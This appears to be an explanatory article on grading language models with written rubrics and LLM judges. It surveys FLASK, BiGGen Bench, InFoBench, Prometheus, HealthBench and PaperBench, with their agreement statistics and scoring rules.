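# Grading Language Models with Written Rubrics: Prometheus, HealthBench, PaperBench and the Step to Rubric Rewards

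## Choosing a rubric: from one overall score to criteria for each question

Rubric-based evaluation grades a language model's free-text answers against a rubric, a written set of criteria. The grader is usually another language model, called a judge. It receives the prompt, the answer and instructions containing the rubric, often with a reference answer (an example of a good answer to compare against). It returns a score, often after a short written explanation. In 2023, researchers commonly asked the judge for little more than one overall score. Over the next two years they wrote criteria for particular skills and then for particular prompts, and by 2025 some were using the resulting scores to train models.

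A multiple-choice question needs no judge, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the right one. For open-ended answers, the older automatic method was to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE is the best-known family of such metrics. These metrics can give a wrong answer a high score, because "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" share almost all their words. They can also give a good answer a low score because its wording differs from the reference. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, treat this second fault as the critical one.

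A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but one overall score doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. A 3 out of 5 could mean a correct essay at twice the permitted length, or a concise one with a wrong date. Vaguer instructions also leave more room for the judge's own biases, and judges of that period tended to give higher scores to long answers and answers in their own style.

### Two forms and three levels of detail

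Rubrics come in two main forms. A scale rubric has one criterion, with a written description of each score, usually from 1 to 5. A checklist rubric has several criteria, usually weighted, that an answer either meets or doesn't. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

Either form can be generic (the same for every prompt), skill-specific (written for a skill such as factuality) or instance-specific (written for one prompt). Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why the sky is blue", and the answer is "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light, so blue reaches us from all over the sky. Physicists call this Rayleigh scattering. It varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength." A judge might grade this answer as follows.

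| Level | Scale rubric | Checklist rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Overall quality: 4 ("accurate and useful, with a small flaw") | Accurate? Yes. On topic? Yes. (2 of 2) |
| By skill (readability) | 3 ("most readers can follow it, but some terms go unexplained") | Short sentences? Yes. Technical terms explained? No. (1 of 2) |
| Instance-specific | 2 ("right cause, but breaks both the length limit and the age limit") | Exactly two sentences? No. Only words a ten-year-old knows? No. Says that air scatters blue light more than red? Yes. (1 of 3) |

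The answer is the same in every cell. Only the instance-specific rubrics mention the child and the two sentences, which were most of what the user asked for.

### Testing a judge

Researchers test a judge by having people grade the same answers and comparing the results. If the scores are numerical, they usually compare them using correlation. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the judge's scores and the human scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) explains that Spearman's correlation compares only the rank order, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathers 13 medical studies with correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69.

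A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores without matching them. A judge that scores every answer one point below the experts has a correlation of 1 with them but never gives the same score. Researchers therefore also use kappa, which measures how often two graders choose the same label, corrected for chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a judge to reach a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and then requires its kappa with people to be close to 0.801, the kappa people reach with one another.

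When people have picked the better of two answers, pairwise accuracy measures how often the judge picks the same one, with 50% expected from guessing.

The common measure for met/not-met decisions on a checklist is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the judge's "met" verdicts that the experts agree with, and recall is the fraction of the experts' "met" verdicts that the judge also reaches. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. But F1 for "met" verdicts can be high even if the judge checks nothing. If the experts mark 80 of 100 criteria as met and the judge marks all 100 as met, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.89. Its F1 for "not met" verdicts is 0, so averaging the two (macro F1) gives a much fairer score of 0.44.

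### From skills to single prompts

In *FLASK*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether a judge agrees more closely with people when it uses a rubric for each skill than when it gives one overall score. They divided what a good answer needs into 12 skills, among them logical correctness, factuality, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, and wrote a rubric with a 1-to-5 scale for each. They then collected 1,740 instances, each a prompt with a reference answer, from 122 existing datasets. GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most for each instance. The judge received the prompt, the reference answer, the answer under test and the rubric for each of those skills, and wrote a rationale before it gave a score.

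For the human side, 10 labelers with degrees in fields from chemistry to economics graded the answers of four models of the day (GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B) to 200 randomly chosen instances. The correlations with their scores were:

| Grader | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.289 | 0.333 |
| GPT-3.5, overall score | 0.450 | 0.360 |
| GPT-3.5, skill rubrics | 0.449 | 0.424 |
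| Claude, overall score | 0.391 | 0.352 |
| Claude, skill rubrics | 0.458 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4, overall score | 0.673 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4, skill rubrics | 0.732 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4, skill rubrics, no rationale | 0.683 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4, skills without the rubric text | 0.696 | 0.646 |
| GPT-4, skill rubrics, no reference answer | 0.566 | 0.516 |

With GPT-4 as judge, skill rubrics raised the Pearson correlation with labelers' scores from 0.673 to 0.732. Part of this modest gain comes from how the comparison was made. The labelers scored each skill separately, so Ye and colleagues counted the judge's overall score as its score for every skill. A single score cannot match a labeler who gives 5 for factuality and 2 for conciseness. Even though this put the overall score at a disadvantage, skill rubrics did not raise the Pearson correlation with GPT-3.5 as judge, although they did raise the Spearman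 correlation.

The reference answer and the choice of judge model mattered more than the rubric text. Removing the written descriptions lowered GPT-4's Pearson correlation by 0.036, while removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.166. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with only an overall score, raised the correlation by 0.223. So in 2023, someone with a weak judge would have gained more from a stronger judge or a reference answer than from refining the rubric.

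Ye and colleagues used more specific criteria for the 89 hardest instances, which include advanced mathematics and chess problems. GPT-4 wrote up to five subquestions for each instance, and the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant ones by hand. The judge scored each subquestion from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 pad its own answers with extra words while keeping the content, and counted how often GPT-4's score stayed the same. This happened least often with an overall score, more often with skill rubrics and most often with the instance-specific subquestions. Scores were also lower with the subquestions, because a general impression of competence no longer earned points. Because the method required extra writing and checking, Ye and colleagues used it only for those 89 instances. The padding test measures only whether scores stay the same,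 so a judge that gave every answer a 3 would pass.

BiGGen Bench tested whether instance-specific rubrics also improve agreement with human ratings. It has 765 instances in 77 tasks, from travel planning to keeping a secret, and each instance has its own 1-to-5 rubric and reference answer. Eighteen co-authors and ten native speakers of other languages wrote the first half by hand, GPT-4 drafted the rest from those examples, and the co-authors then checked instances they had not written. Kim and colleagues collected 3,236 human ratings to test the judges. With the benchmark's own rubrics, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.623 with the human ratings. An open judge from the Prometheus family, further trained on GPT-4's feedback on this benchmark, reached 0.577.

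They also swapped the rubrics. Instance-specific criteria gave the highest correlation, as one would hope. But FLASK's skill rubrics did worse than a generic rubric, the opposite of what Ye and colleagues had found. Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, ran much the same comparison on 2,780 of the human-rated answers. They removed the reference answers, because they had noticed that judges often leaned on the reference and overlooked the rubric. Their Pearson correlations were:

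| Rubric | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request for a 1-to-5 score) | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| Generic | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
| By skill (FLASK) | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| Instance-specific, model-written | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.333 |
| Instance-specific, from BiGGen Bench | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

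For the two stronger judges, the benchmark's own rubrics added more than 0.13 to the best generic result, over twice what GPT-4 gained from FLASK's skill rubrics. Mixtral and Prometheus 2 did slightly worse with either generic or skill rubrics than with no rubric.

Kim and colleagues suspect that skill rubrics helped in FLASK but hurt in BiGGen Bench because the two benchmarks were built in a different order. Ye and colleagues fixed FLASK's 12 skills first and then matched them to suitable prompts, whereas the BiGGen Bench team wrote the prompts first, so a ready-made skill may miss the point of the task. How the humans scored the responses probably matters too. FLASK's labelers graded with the skill rubrics, which gives a judge using the same rubrics an advantage. BiGGen Bench's instance-specific rubrics would give a judge the same advantage, to whatever extent its human graders worked from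 those criteria. A rubric can raise agreement with human scores by making the judge more discerning, or just by giving it the humans' criteria. The latter is good enough for many purposes, provided those criteria are the right ones.

### Scale or checklist

BiGGen Bench kept the 1-to-5 scale. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead broke each of its 500 instructions into yes/no questions, 2,250 in total. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, each with a numbered customer label, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether every review is one sentence long. The score is the share of all 2,250 questions answered yes, so every question has equal weight.

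The clearest evidence for this form is that human experts agreed more when they used it. Three experts graded five models' answers to 50 of the instructions, first with a 1-to-5 score and then with the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of grades into verdicts on which of two models had done better. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.284 with the scores and 0.532 with the questions. Having already seen the answers may have helped the experts a little in the second round, but the gap is wide.

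GPT-4 gave the same yes/no verdict as the expert majority 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. GPT-4's grading cost $19.40, the crowd workers' $187.50, and the experts' $1,416. The 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always said yes could also have a high agreement rate. When GPT-4 graded six models on the full benchmark, it counted between 78% and 89% of the requirements as met. Separate F1 scores for yes and no verdicts would have shown whether GPT-4 did better than such a judge.

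Weighting every question equally is a weakness. If the user asked for a warm letter and got a warm poem, failing to write a letter surely matters more than getting the tone right. *TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) had four students rank the questions within InFoBench instructions by importance. Their rankings correlated at 0.74, which suggests that people largely agree on what matters most. A language model arranged the same questions in a tree, with "Is it a letter?" above "Is the letter warm?", and its rankings correlated with the students' at 0.72. *TOWER* then gives each question a weight of 1 divided by its level in the tree.

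It is less clear that a checklist makes a model a better judge. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judge models with checklists that GPT-4o had written in six different ways. The judges answered the checklist items and then gave an overall verdict. When picking the better of two answers, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. Using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts had disagreed made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist-writing method. When the judges scored answers from 1 to 5, the same selective use made no significant difference in any combination. However, the human scores in the second test were inconsistent, with correlations of only 0.353 on easy prompts and 0.519 on hard ones, so the null result may be due as much to the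 graders as to the checklists.

The scale is cheaper because it needs only one judgment per answer, and it allows partial credit. A checklist can need a separate judgment for every item. Ziems and colleagues put the price of running one model through InFoBench at about $15 in 2024. Prices have fallen steeply since, and writing the criteria is now probably the larger expense. Models can do some of the writing. The model-written rubrics of Zhan and colleagues recovered a good part of the benefit of BiGGen Bench's own rubrics, but only when the model was given three of the benchmark's rubrics as examples for each type of task. Without examples, GPT-4o mini's correlation fell from 0.472 to 0.410, no better than with the generic rubric.

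The checklist is stricter, which suits a requirement like "exactly ten reviews", but a yes or no on "moving" or "insightful" leaves out most of what a reader would want to say. Its results are also much easier to verify, because a person who doubts one "no" can look at one sentence, while a person who doubts a 3 out of 5 has to grade the whole answer again. This helps only if the items are the right ones, and adding more items doesn't ensure that. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, the judges' correlation with experts fell when the researchers split the rubric into many fine items. It was highest after they added guidance from specialists on what to look for in each task. HealthBench and PaperBench, two checklist benchmarks from 2025, drew this kind of knowledge from physicians and paper authors, respectively.

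## Training an open judge to follow a written scale: Prometheus

In 2023, a researcher who wanted to grade answers by a custom criterion, such as whether an email is formal enough to send to one's boss, mostly had to use GPT-4. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) describe three problems with this in *Prometheus*. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model. OpenAI could change it at any time, so the same answer might later get a different score. And grading four models in four sizes each on 1,000 instances could cost more than $2,000. The open models of the time were not good enough to replace GPT-4. Even Meta's Llama-2-Chat 70B followed custom rubrics poorly, and it was hard to make it give a score in a form that a program could read.

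Kim and colleagues therefore trained a small open model, Prometheus, to grade the way GPT-4 does. It uses scale rubrics with scores from 1 to 5.

### Building the training data

GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the training set, which is called the Feedback Collection. The work had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 received four of these at a time as examples, wrote a new rubric and then paraphrased it. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics.
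3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to which the criterion was relevant, making 20,000, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score. That made 100,000 answers, 20,000 at each score.

The fourth step reverses ordinary grading by giving GPT-4 a score and asking it to write an answer that would get that score. This made it easy to balance the scores. The researchers could also ask for every answer to have as many sentences as the reference answer, so that Prometheus wouldn't learn to reward length. But each label records the score GPT-4 was aiming for, and an answer meant to get a 2 may read like a 3. When GPT-4 later graded answers made this way, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the intended ones.

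The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to write feedback first and a score second. One of their examples has these four inputs and two outputs:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
| Input: answer to grade | An explanation that begins with "a biochemical reaction", gives chemical formulas and mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts |
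| Input: rubric | "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?", plus a description of each score |
| Input: reference answer | An explanation that would earn a 5 |
| Output: feedback | Generally understandable, but several terms go unexplained, and a relatable analogy would have helped |
| Output: score | 3 |

GPT-4 also gave this answer a 3, and human annotators rated the two pieces of feedback as equally good, but both had flaws. GPT-4 praised the answer for analogies it doesn't contain, and Prometheus listed "photosynthesis" among the difficult words, though that was the word the answer was supposed to explain.

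### Agreement with people and with GPT-4

For the human test, annotators graded 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Prometheus 13B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with theirs, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so Prometheus's lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-3.5 is too large for that.

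The 45 answers also included no coding or mathematics, areas where Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. In an example from their appendix, a C++ program is supposed to count how often one word appears in a file, but it overwrites that word as it reads and so counts every word. GPT-4 identified the bug and scored the program 3, while Prometheus judged it correct and scored it 5.

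The annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time. They mostly faulted GPT-4 for being vague and Prometheus for being too critical. But people can prefer feedback that is wrong. In one riddle, a pole's shadow falls to Suresh's right just after sunrise, and the question is which way he is facing. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct answer, south, and Prometheus's gave west, but the annotators rejected GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

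A larger test compared the judges with GPT-4 instead of people. Feedback Bench, in the first column, contains new instructions and rubrics made by the same process as the training data, and its reference scores are the ones the answers were intended to get. Vicuna Bench and MT Bench each contain 80 chat prompts, and the researchers wrote rubrics for them by hand. For these two and FLASK, the reference scores are those GPT-4 gave after reading the answers, so GPT-4's own row shows how consistently it scores the same answers.

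| Judge | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, untrained as a judge | 0.450 | 0.211 | -0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, trained on FLASK data | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Training helped on every test set, but the correlation of 0.860 on prompts like those used in training fell by almost half on prompts from other benchmarks. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because their training instructions are long and detailed, while the benchmark prompts are short. The model trained on FLASK data likewise had the advantage of familiar data on FLASK, where it beat Prometheus.

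*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up paper, compares the original Prometheus 13B with FLASK's human scores, which cover 2,000 answers. The correlation was 0.449, about the same as GPT-3.5's 0.450 and well below GPT-4's 0.679. FLASK's rubrics are fixed, so this doesn't test custom criteria, but it is a better guide than 45 answers to how well Prometheus agrees with people on unfamiliar prompts.

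### Where the judge's skill comes from

To find out what Prometheus relies on, the researchers retrained the 7B model several times, leaving out one component each time. The correlations were:

| Training data | Feedback Bench, familiar rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
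| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer lowered performance on new rubrics by 0.221, more than twice the 0.102 drop from removing the rubric. In FLASK, removing the reference answer had also hurt GPT-4 more than removing the rubric. More surprisingly, the 7B model without a rubric did as well on this test as GPT-4 did with one (0.745 against 0.743).

A judge can probably do this because the other inputs reflect the rubric. GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit a rubric, so the instruction hints at what matters. It also wrote the reference answer to earn a 5 on that rubric, so a judge can do much of the grading by checking how far an answer falls short of the reference. Much of Prometheus's skill on its own test set therefore seems to lie in comparing answers with the reference. On Vicuna Bench, however, the rubric contributed about as much as the reference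 answer (0.102 against 0.108), so the model had also learned to use the criteria to some extent.

An independent test was less favourable to Prometheus. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) used the same data to train DeBERTa, a much smaller model that picks a score without writing text. It reached 0.813 on new rubrics, not far below the 0.869 they measured for Prometheus 13B. This casts doubt on how much the written feedback contributes, since a model can evidently learn these scores without it.

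They then tested Prometheus 7B on particular aspects of quality. In detecting factual errors in answers to questions, its accuracy was 48.9% with the original prompt and 47.9% with a prompt that asked specifically about such errors, both near chance. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. For toxic messages, the specific prompt lowered Prometheus's accuracy from 81.2% to 77.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judge into a classifier for the kind of data it was trained on. Yes-or-no detection is a harsh test for a model trained on a five-point scale, but a judge that follows custom criteria should have improved at least a little when told what to look for.

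### The reward-model test

Kim and colleagues also tested whether Prometheus might work as a reward model, which supplies the score that reinforcement learning trains another model to increase. They used HHH Alignment, 221 pairs of answers in which people had marked the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Prometheus scored each answer separately, without a reference answer, and the researchers counted how often the preferred answer got the higher score.

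The 13B model was right 79.19% of the time, compared with 73.76% for its base model and 88.69% for GPT-4. It also beat two dedicated reward models, which reached 58.82% and 76.02%. The gain over the base model is 12 pairs out of 221, but the model improved by a similar amount on a second set, from 52.34% to 57.72%, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Ties are a bigger worry, because equal rewards don't steer training toward either answer. Two answers often get the same score on a five-point scale, so the researchers had Prometheus grade tied pairs again, with some randomness in its output, until one answer scored higher. They left training a model on Prometheus's scores to future work.

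### Prometheus 2 and later open judges

Prometheus 2 can also compare two answers directly. To create training data for this, Kim and colleagues paired the five answers to each instruction in the Feedback Collection, which gives ten pairs per instruction, and had GPT-4 write feedback comparing each pair. They trained one model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then merged the two by averaging their parameters. In the simplest form, the merged model is α × (scoring model) + (1 − α) × (comparing model), where α is the scoring model's weight in the average.

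Merging worked better than training one model on both tasks. With Mixtral 8x7B as the base, the merged model's scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's on three benchmarks, compared with 0.595 for a model trained on both tasks together and 0.625 for one trained only to score. Prometheus 2's correlation with FLASK's human scores was 0.555, up from 0.449 for the first version. Much of that rise may come from the newer base model, since Mixtral reached 0.420 before any training as a judge, while Llama-2-Chat 13B, the first version's base, reached 0.263.

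Researchers soon used Prometheus 2 to train other models. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) had a model write 12 answers to each prompt. Prometheus 2 then scored each answer using every other answer in turn as the reference. The answers with the best and worst average scores became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better answer of a pair. After three rounds of training, Llama-2-13B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 8.2% to 15.3%. The win rate rose only to 12.8% when Prometheus 2 scored the answers without references.

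By 2025, general open models had caught up with Prometheus 2 on many tests. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reused the original 1,000 rubrics to train judges for several languages. On RewardBench, which asks a judge to pick the better of two answers, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B was right 78.2% of the time and Prometheus 2 7B 72.1%. The paper's 7B judge, trained from that Qwen model, did slightly worse than the untuned version, at 76.8%. But training improved its scoring of single answers. Its rank correlation with human ratings of literary translations rose from 0.18 to 0.44. When the judge chose the best of 30 answers from a model, its choice beat that model's default answer 66.4% of the time, up from 55.9% with untuned Qwen.

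In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on RM-Bench, which also uses pairs of answers. Prometheus 2 7B scored 55.0%, barely above chance, while the untuned Qwen3-4B scored 74.0%. Prometheus 2 led only on Feedback Bench, its own benchmark. They trained the R3 judges on a wider mix of 45 datasets, including the Feedback Collection, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. This training raised Qwen3-4B's RM-Bench score to 80.6%. In a test with a 14B judge, leaving out the reasoning lowered the RM-Bench score by 12.3 points, and leaving out the rubrics lowered it by 7.2.

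*JudgePanel* (2026) later compared specialised judges with general models on four benchmarks and found that the specialised ones, even those with 70 billion parameters, didn't consistently do better. Specialised judges may still be worth training for speed. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) built a judge that writes nothing and instead measures how closely an answer matches the description of each score. On rubrics held out from training, it chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, against 49.8% for an untuned Qwen3-8B, and with very long descriptions it was almost 19 times faster. Given Prometheus's results outside Feedback Bench, RubriX's accuracy would be worth testing on rubrics from an unrelated source.

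General models are also more flexible. Kim and colleagues pointed out that Prometheus 2 can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers, and doesn't cover checklists. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses a general open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to check each item of a checklist separately. The quality of the rubric may now be the harder problem. *RubricBench* (2026) found that the same judges reached better verdicts with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they had written themselves, and that giving them more computation didn't close the gap.

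## Writing expert checklists and testing the grader: HealthBench and PaperBench

In spring 2025, OpenAI released two checklist benchmarks with criteria from experts: HealthBench, on health conversations, and PaperBench, on replicating machine-learning research. For both, researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, criterion by criterion.

### HealthBench: points for and against

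HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test has to answer the user's last message. The users are patients and clinicians, and they write in many languages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries took part. Each conversation has its own rubric, and together the rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria, or almost ten per conversation. The criteria check, for example, whether an answer includes necessary facts and avoids jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

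A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each one. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule:

score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Suppose a user writes that her father has sudden, crushing chest pain. An invented rubric might look like this:

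| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes |
| Explains what to do until it arrives | +7 | No |
| Uses plain language | +5 | Yes |
| States as certain that it is a heart attack | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 22, a score of 0.32. Without the overconfident diagnosis, it would have scored 0.68.

In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, and takes away 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It also gives 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call anyone, so it earned −3 out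 of 25. Adding a sentence at the top telling the clinician to call for help would have raised the score to 17, because the rubric counts that omission twice.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe a final step that raises any negative score to 0. This step probably applies to a model's average and not to each answer, since GPT-4o has a score of exactly 0.0 on the hardest 1,000 conversations. If it applied to each answer, GPT-4o could average 0.0 only by earning practically nothing on every conversation.

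OpenAI sorts the conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, context-seeking, global health, health data tasks, communication suited to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and response depth. It sorts the criteria into five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. A conversation about an emergency can therefore have one criterion for accuracy and another for communication quality, and a model's score can be broken down by theme or by axis.

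There are also two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations, each with at least one positive criterion from a group of 34 that physicians had validated jointly. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that the models of the time found especially difficult. OpenAI published these scores, in percent, for its own models:

| Model | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
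| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

By 2025, strong models scored so close to the maximum on the Consensus subset that it barely distinguished them. GPT-5-thinking-mini scored 96.5, slightly higher than the larger GPT-5-thinking.

### The judge and the physicians

To test the judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether model answers met the 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians, on 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that marked everything as met would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

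This is decent evidence that the judge is reliable, but it covers only 34 criteria, which physicians had already agreed were important. Most of the other roughly 48,000 criteria apply to a single conversation, and the judge could do better or worse on those. Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is also a modest standard, because they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that nearly all of that disagreement depended on the particular case, and that physicians split mostly over borderline answers. Differences in strictness between physicians were not the main cause, as the physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion being graded explained 15.8% of the variation in whether answers passed, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

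Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation was one avoidable cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement in these conversations were 2.55 times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty. The odds hardly changed when the medicine itself was uncertain. Writers of similar benchmarks may therefore gain more from clarifying vague prompts than from refining the criteria, although even missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

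*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench's criteria because physicians assigned the points by hand, without stating why one item should count for more than another or formally linking the points to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS instead derives its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. The complaint about weights is fair, since a reader can't tell why fluids are worth 7 points and a dose 8. But guidelines are less useful for judging whether an explanation suits a frightened layperson, which is part of what HealthBench grades.

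OpenAI also compared its models with physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians who wrote their own answers. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A rubric that rewards every relevant fact probably favours a model's page-long answer over a doctor's three sentences.

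### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a harder test based on the work clinicians bring to ChatGPT. It covers advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. The final test has 525 cases, chosen from 15,079 candidates, and about a third come from physicians who were trying to make a model fail. Hicks and colleagues also over-represented, by a factor of about 3.5, cases that were difficult for recent OpenAI models.

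The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with clinical search. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

By September 2026 the best general models had outscored the specialised product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 63.4% for the model itself, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, which should reduce the advantage of long answers.

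OpenAI wrote this test, supplied the judge and ran the comparison. Its choice of cases puts its own models at a disadvantage, because a case that an OpenAI model handled badly may be easy for another company's model. Its choice of judge could favour OpenAI's models if GPT-5.4 gives higher scores to answers in its own style. Having another company's model grade the same answers would show how much the scores depend on the judge.

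OpenAI still uses the original test. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) lists both versions among the company's health evaluations. By then, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and OpenAI turns their feedback into further rubrics.

### PaperBench: a tree of requirements

A PaperBench task is far larger than a medical question. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and asked them to replicate the experiments. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without using the papers' original code. A human expert needs at least several days to replicate one paper.

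The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top item is a statement such as "the core contributions have been reproduced", which is divided into the separate contributions and then into smaller and smaller requirements. The researchers kept dividing until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The lowest items, called leaves, are graded pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Each item has a weight relative to the others under the same heading, based on importance, not difficulty.

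A program calculates the score by taking weighted averages from the leaves upwards. Suppose a small tree has two branches. Branch A has a weight of 3 and two leaves, one with a weight of 2 that passes and one with a weight of 1 that fails. Branch B has a weight of 1, and its only leaf fails.

- Branch A: (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67
- Branch B: 0
- Whole tree: (3 × 0.67 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.50

Only one of the three leaves passed, but it had the largest weight in the most heavily weighted branch. The weights also prevent a section from dominating the score just because it has more leaves.

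The leaves come in three types, illustrated here with paraphrased leaves about a method for predicting which examples a model will forget during further training.

| Type | What the judge decides | Main evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the code look correct? | Source code | The code builds the required datasets from a model's predictions |
| Execution | Did this step run? | Source code and the log of the run | The method ran without one of its components, and the scores were saved |
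| Result Match | Do the results agree with the paper's? | The log and output files | Removing that component lowers the score in every setting |

Result Match leaves would be enough to define a replication, but if PaperBench used only those, an agent that wrote nearly all the code and made one fatal mistake would get no credit. The other two leaf types give such an agent partial credit.

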